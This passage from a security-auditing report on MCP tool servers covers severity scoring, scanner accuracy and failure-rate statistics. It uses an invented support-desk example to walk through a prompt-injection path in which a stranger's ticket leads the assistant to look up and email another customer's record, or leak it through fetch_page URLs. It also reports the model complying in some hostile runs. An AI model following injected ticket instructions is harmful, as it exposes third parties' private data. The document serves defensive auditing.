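Suppose two reviewers label 100 incidents as either "prompt injection" or "something else", and agree on 70. Each chooses "prompt injection" 60 times, so by chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

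Neither *MCP-38* nor Padilla, who worked alone, reports such a test. CWE labels are far from consistent, as the conflicting records for Arcade MCP showed. A new list could therefore improve on CWE without being perfect, but showing that it does would require measuring the consistency of both.

OWASP has taken a step in this direction with another of its lists, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition, which draws on thousands of real incidents and has more links to CWE. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the announcement that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, now in third place. CWE already lists that risk as CWE-250, which favours Lai and Spring's view. The announcement doesn't give a figure for how consistently people assigned the incidents to categories.

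### How AIVSS adjusts severity

CVSS base scores describe a flaw but don't account for the agent that might trigger it. OWASP's AIVSS (easily confused with AISVS) is a scoring system, currently at version 0.8, intended to correct this. It adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score using ten "amplification factors", which reflect properties such as the agent's autonomy and the tools it can use. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations.

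A flaw in Anthropic's Git server (CVE-2025-68144) let a caller overwrite files, and GitHub gave it a CVSS base score of 6.3, or medium. That score is the same whether a company's agent reads only the company's own code and asks before every call, or reads public bug reports and works unattended. The second agent is far more likely to receive a hostile instruction and act on it.

A simplified formula shows what amplification does. It closes part of the gap between the base score and 10:

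*adjusted score = base + (10 − base) × a*

Here *a* is 0 for a program with no agent-like properties and 1 for an agent with all of them to the full. This is an illustration and not the AIVSS equation. With an *a* of 0.2 for the cautious agent and 0.8 for the unattended one, the results are as follows. The last column uses the 8.7 that VulnCheck gave to almost the same flaw in another Git server:

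| | Base score 6.3 | Base score 8.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS alone | 6.3, medium | 8.7, high |
| Cautious agent | 7.0, high | 9.0, critical |
| Unattended agent | 9.3, critical | 9.7, critical |

The adjustment distinguishes between the two companies, which the base score can't do. It also carries over any disagreement about the base score, so one scorer rates the cautious agent "high" and the other rates it "critical". Because the scale ends at 10, amplified scores also cluster near the top. If most flaws in autonomous agents are rated critical, the score no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first.

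AIVSS does arithmetic on ordinal ratings, a weakness that OWASP acknowledges. Ratings such as "none", "partial" and "full" have an order, but the distances between them aren't known. An agent with partial autonomy isn't necessarily half as risky as one with full autonomy, yet a formula that adds or multiplies such ratings treats them as measured quantities. Critics have long made the same complaint about CVSS, whose scores AIVSS builds on.

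Some properties may also count twice. CVSS already scores an attack higher when it needs no user action, and an autonomy factor could raise the score again for much the same reason. A company can instead adjust CVSS for its own circumstances, but CVSS has no specific setting for how often a model follows instructions in hostile text or which other tools the model can access.

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS deals well with the GitHub attack. CVSS scores a vulnerability in a product, and the GitHub server worked as designed, so a scorer has to decide what the vulnerable product is. Until that is decided, AIVSS has no base score to amplify. When there is a base score, a company should report it next to the adjusted score, with the reason for each factor, so readers can see how much of the adjusted score comes from the flaw and how much from the agent.

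## How would one server be audited against both kinds of list?

An auditor who has both kinds of list should start with the generic one, because its tests mostly give clear answers and its repairs work whatever the model does. The example here is invented, including all of its test results. An online furniture shop runs a tool server at a public web address for its customer-support staff. Anna answers private customers and Ben answers business customers, each with an AI assistant that can call four tools:

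| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns a customer's message, given the ticket number |
| `search_customers` | Finds a customer's record by name |
| `fetch_page` | Fetches a web page, such as a courier's tracking page |
| `send_email` | Sends a text to any address |

All the assistants use the same API key. The auditor has the source code, test accounts for Anna and Ben, and a copy of the server with made-up customer data, so the tests can't expose real records or send real email.

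### Seven generic items

| | Item | Source | Test | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callers need a credential | CWE-306 | Call each tool with no key, then with an empty one | Pass | None |
| 2 | Users can run only the tools they are allowed | CWE-862 | Call all four tools from an account that may only read tickets | Fail: the shared key opens every tool | Give each user a separate token and check its scopes in every tool |
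| 3 | Users see only their own team's records | CWE-639 | As Ben, request one of Anna's tickets by number | Fail | Compare the ticket's team with the user in the verified token |
| 4 | Search text can't change the database query | CWE-89 | Search for a name that contains a quotation mark | Fail: the database reports a syntax error | Use a parameterised query |
| 5 | `fetch_page` can't reach internal addresses | CWE-918 | Request an internal test page directly, then through a redirect | Fail: the redirect works | Check the IP address at connection and after every redirect |
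| 6 | A subject line can't add recipients | CWE-93 | Put a line break and a second recipient in the subject | Fail: the second inbox gets the email | Use a mail library that rejects line breaks in headers |
| 7 | Secrets stay out of results and logs | CWE-209, CWE-532 | Install a fake mail password, stop the mail service and search the reply and logs for the password | Fail: the error message contains it | Return a general error and log only selected fields |

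The auditor can't test item 3 until the developers have repaired item 2, because the server can't distinguish Anna from Ben while everyone shares one key. To test item 2, the auditor calls each tool by name, including any that the server hides from that account.

For item 5, the internal test page contains a random word. If that word appears in the tool's result, the server must have fetched the page. A slow reply, like the 11.9-second one in Padilla's SSRF case, would be weaker evidence.

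The developers fix all six failures. The auditor then repeats all seven tests, because new login code can break a check that used to work. This time the server passes all of them.

### The path that remains

1. A stranger emails the shop about a delivery. The message also tells the assistant to include the address and order history of another customer, Maria, in its answer.
2. Anna asks her assistant to deal with the new ticket.
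3. The model calls `read_ticket`. Anna may read this ticket, so the server returns the message.
4. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the task and calls `search_customers`. Maria is a private customer, so Anna may see her record.
5. The model calls `send_email` with the record in the text. Anna may send email, and the subject line is clean.

The stranger has Maria's address even though every generic check worked. Here a single server combines private data, outside text and a way to send data out, the same combination that leaked the GitHub user's salary.

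Even with `send_email` blocked, the model could send the record to the stranger by putting it in a web address on the stranger's site and passing that address to `fetch_page`. The fix for item 5 would allow this, because it blocks only internal addresses and the stranger's site is public.

### Five agent-specific items

| | Item | Source | Test | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each tool's description keeps to that tool's job | OWASP MCP03 | Read the full `tools/list` response | Pass, after a question to the developers | None |
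| 9 | A changed description needs new approval | *MCP-38*, threat MCP-16 | Change one word on the test copy and reconnect | Fail: the model gets the new text at once | Compare hashes and withhold the changed tool |
| 10 | One customer's ticket can't bring out another's record | *MCP-38*, threat MCP-17 | Try to send Maria's test record out through each tool | Fail: email and web requests both work | Tie lookups, replies and conversations to one ticket |
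| 11 | A person approves each outgoing email | AISVS | Approve one email, change its text and send it again | Fail: the approval covers the whole tool | Tie each approval to one recipient and text, and let it work once |
| 12 | The model ignores instructions in tickets | OWASP MCP06 | Run 30 hostile tickets ten times each | Fail: the model tries to comply in 9 of 300 runs | Screen tickets or change the model, then test again |

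The question in item 8 was about `search_customers`. Its description includes an instruction for the model to look up the customer before answering any ticket, which is reasonable for this tool.

For item 10, the obvious repair is to let the assistant reply only to the person who opened the ticket. This fails because that person is the attacker. The lookup needs a limit too, so the developers change three tools:

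- `search_customers` takes a ticket number instead of a name. It returns a record only if the ticket came from the email address stored in that record.
- `send_email` takes a ticket number and a text, and the server replies to the address the ticket came from. If the stranger forges Maria's address, the reply goes to Maria.
- `fetch_page` takes a tracking number, and the server builds the courier's web address itself.

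If Anna asks the assistant to deal with ten tickets at once, it might still read a genuine ticket from Maria and the stranger's ticket in the same conversation, then copy Maria's details into the reply to the stranger. The host therefore has to start a new conversation for each ticket, with a token that works only for that ticket. To test this, the auditor puts a random word in Maria's record, has the assistant handle her ticket and then the stranger's, and searches for that word in everything the host sends to the model for the stranger's ticket.

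Because of these limits, Anna has to find the buyer's record herself when a customer asks about a gift that someone else paid for.

Items 9 and 11, as well as the separate conversations, depend on the host, so an auditor with access only to the server should record them as untested.

### Which answers are firm?

A firm answer is one that the same test will give every time on the same version. The generic items in this audit all have one. The agent-specific items are mixed:

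| Item | What a pass establishes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 8, descriptions | A person has read every description | How a particular model will interpret them |
| 9, changed descriptions | The host withholds a changed tool | Whether Anna reads the new text before approving it |
| 10, other customers' records | The tools and the host keep Maria's record out of the stranger's conversation | Whether the reply is otherwise correct |
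| 11, approval | No email leaves without a matching approval | Whether the person notices a problem in the text |
| 12, hostile tickets | The model resisted these tickets in these runs | Whether it will resist the next one |

The audit's definite answers come from rules that ordinary code enforces when the model calls a tool. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes such rules, including single-use approvals and explicit labels for data transfers. It tests two independent implementations, one in a central runtime and one in a gateway, so a company may be able to add these controls without rebuilding its host.

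Screening tickets only lowers the probability of harm. *MCP-Guard* (2025) describes a filter for MCP traffic whose first stage checks for known patterns. That stage's alarms were right 97.67% of the time, but it caught only 38.89% of attacks. Adding a trained detector brought accuracy to about 96% on the project's own benchmark. Such a filter could be worth adding to the support server, but it can't replace the limits in item 10.

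### How far can code scanning go?

Automated tools can do some of this testing, but a tool with low precision wastes the auditor's time on false reports, and one with low recall misses many real flaws.

Zha and colleagues ran five tools on the same 100 servers and checked the reports by hand:

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
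| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model reading the code alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own system | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner, in its code-reading mode | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP, the most precise tool, found 105 real single-tool flaws but missed another 43 that AI-Infra-Guard found, which is at least 29% of the 148 they found between them.

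Part of the reason is that SCAN-MCP filters its initial reports. Without the filters, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real. The filters removed 325 false reports and 44 real ones. That is reasonable in a survey of 10,121 servers, but an auditor checking one server should probably leave the filters off, since that would mean reading only about five reports instead of one or two.

*Unsafe by Flow* measures recall on 32 known MCP vulnerabilities. CodeQL found one, Semgrep eight, Snyk Code ten and MCPScan eleven. The paper's own system, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. CodeQL found so few because its default queries don't recognise an MCP tool's arguments as outside input. Sun and colleagues' VIPER-MCP also uses CodeQL, but adds more than 1,200 lines of queries. An audit report should therefore name the queries as well as the scanner.

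Sun and colleagues tested VIPER-MCP and two other tools on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Tool | Vulnerable servers found | Clean servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 35 | 32 |

VIPER-MCP had an advantage because it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it found 53 of the other 63, a recall of 84%. It looks only for command injection, path traversal and SSRF, so on the support server it could have found the redirect in item 5 but would have missed the SQL injection in item 4.

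Cisco's scanner flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the clean ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups in this test. The scanner relied on tool descriptions and metadata, which rarely reveal a coding mistake.

In all three comparisons by tool developers, the developers' own system came first. The figures also come from different servers and use different definitions of success, so they can't be combined into one ranking. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives the same warning about published defences.

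Scanners have done worse in smaller tests by outsiders. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran three scanners on 33 local servers. Pattern matching produced 27 detections, and only six were genuine concerns. All eight "prompt injection" detections were ordinary instructions to call one tool before another, much like the one in the description of `search_customers`.

Scanners for agent skills also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) compares three of them on 61,990 skills, of which 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 446 by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that agreement between any two scanners has a kappa of at most 0.082, barely above chance. The scanners check different features, so some disagreement is natural, but a company that blocks whatever one scanner flags would block a very different set of skills with another.

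### What does probing add, and when must a person check?

A probe sends requests to a running server and examines the replies, so it can catch flaws that depend on how the operator has set up the server. It can also rule out some false alarms, such as a string that looks like a password but is only a placeholder. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such runtime evidence with an analysis of tool descriptions and results. On the paper's benchmark of 1,880 cases, the system's F1 scores were 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file access. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

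Padilla's Corvus grades each finding from 0 to 100 by the strength of its evidence:

| Score | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Direct confirmation that code ran | Reported, then checked by a person |
| 71–84 | A large timing difference or other strong behaviour | Reported, then checked by a person |
| 40–70 | A moderate timing difference | Reported, but checked by a person only at 70 |
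| 1–39 | A matching phrase alone | Left out of the standard report file |

For critical and high-severity findings, Padilla also builds a separate demonstration and runs it before writing an advisory. Padilla calls the score thresholds heuristics, so a score of 80 doesn't mean 80% of such findings are real.

The cut-offs suit a scan of hundreds of servers. For one server, a person should check every finding of 40 or above. They should also read all the tool descriptions, because Corvus would leave a poisoned description out of its standard report if a suspicious phrase were the only evidence.

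Some questions need human judgment, whatever the score. Corvus can't determine whether Ben is supposed to see Anna's tickets. It also doesn't test whether hostile text can mislead a host's model, and neither does the code analysis by Kumar and colleagues. The support server could therefore pass both checks while the path from the stranger's ticket to Maria's record was still open.

A clean probe result also covers only the kinds of messages the probe sent. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the official Python and TypeScript kits for places where the code doesn't enforce the MCP specification, and confirmed 13 gaps in one and 19 in the other. Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite, because the suite mostly sends valid messages and these gaps appear only with invalid ones.

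### Can a model do the judging?

The MCPGuard study also shows how differently fixed rules and a model's judgement can perform. For requirements with an exact form, such as a number between 0 and 1, the system compared the specification with the code mechanically. For requirements written as prose, GPT-5.5 read the relevant functions and decided whether a check was missing. The researchers then tested each suspicion or reviewed the surrounding code:

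| Method | Suspected gaps | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical comparison | 44 | 27 (61%) |
| Model's judgement | 39 | 5 (13%) |

The model voted three times on each rule, and a suspicion needed at least two votes. Voting reduces random variation, but it doesn't help when every vote is based on the same incomplete excerpt. In one case, the model flagged a function for accepting requests before the connection was ready. The function didn't check whether the connection was ready, but another layer of the program had already rejected such requests.

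The prose requirements were also harder to check, so the gap between 61% and 13% isn't purely a measure of the model. The five confirmed gaps were still worth finding, since the mechanical comparison couldn't have detected them. An auditor can use a model in the same way, to suggest where to look, and then test each suggestion. (An earlier paper also titled *MCPGuard*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), is a survey of attacks and defences and reports no precision or recall.)

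### How many clean runs are enough?

After the developers add a filter for hostile tickets, the auditor repeats the test for item 12. The model doesn't try to comply in any of the 300 runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model's output varies and a rare failure may not have occurred in those runs.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

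*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues ran each attack 15 times per platform. Even if all 15 attempts fail, the attack could still work as often as about one time in five. Similarly, the scanner VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 clean servers, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.3%.

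A bound of 1% may not be good enough for a support desk. If each hostile ticket has a 1% chance of working and a stranger sends 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

The auditor's 300 runs aren't fully independent either, because they use only 30 different tickets. If the model resists a ticket once, it will probably resist it again. In the worst case, the ten repeats of each ticket add nothing and the test amounts to 30 runs, with an upper bound of 10%. More tickets would therefore be more informative than more repeats, although some repeats are needed to catch a ticket that works only occasionally.

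An adaptive attacker is a more serious problem for the formula, because the bound applies only to tickets like those in the test, and an attacker can study each refusal and write a better ticket. The VIPER-MCP experiments by Sun and colleagues give an idea of how much this helps. Their system triggered flaws in 120 of 130 servers when it scored each attempt and developed the most promising ones, but in only 77 when it chose attempts to develop at random with the same budget. Against one server, the model neutralised a hostile argument for several rounds before a reworded request got it through intact, so an auditor who stopped after the first few rounds would have recorded a pass.

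The auditor should therefore report two results for item 12. The first is the number of failures on a fixed set of tickets, which the shop can rerun whenever it changes the model or the filter. The second is the result from a tester who may adapt, and the auditor should report it with the number of attempts the tester had and the feedback they could see. No simple formula turns this second result into an upper bound.

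On the support server, the auditor should also compare the conversation with the mail service's log, because the assistant's final answer might not mention an extra email. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents' processes did in the operating system, along with the tool definitions and the conversation. Detectors that used both kinds of evidence generally did better than those that used one.

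If the adaptive tester misleads the model, the stranger may get a wrong answer or a promise of a refund the shop never offered. They won't get Maria's record, because the repairs for item 10 keep it out of that conversation.
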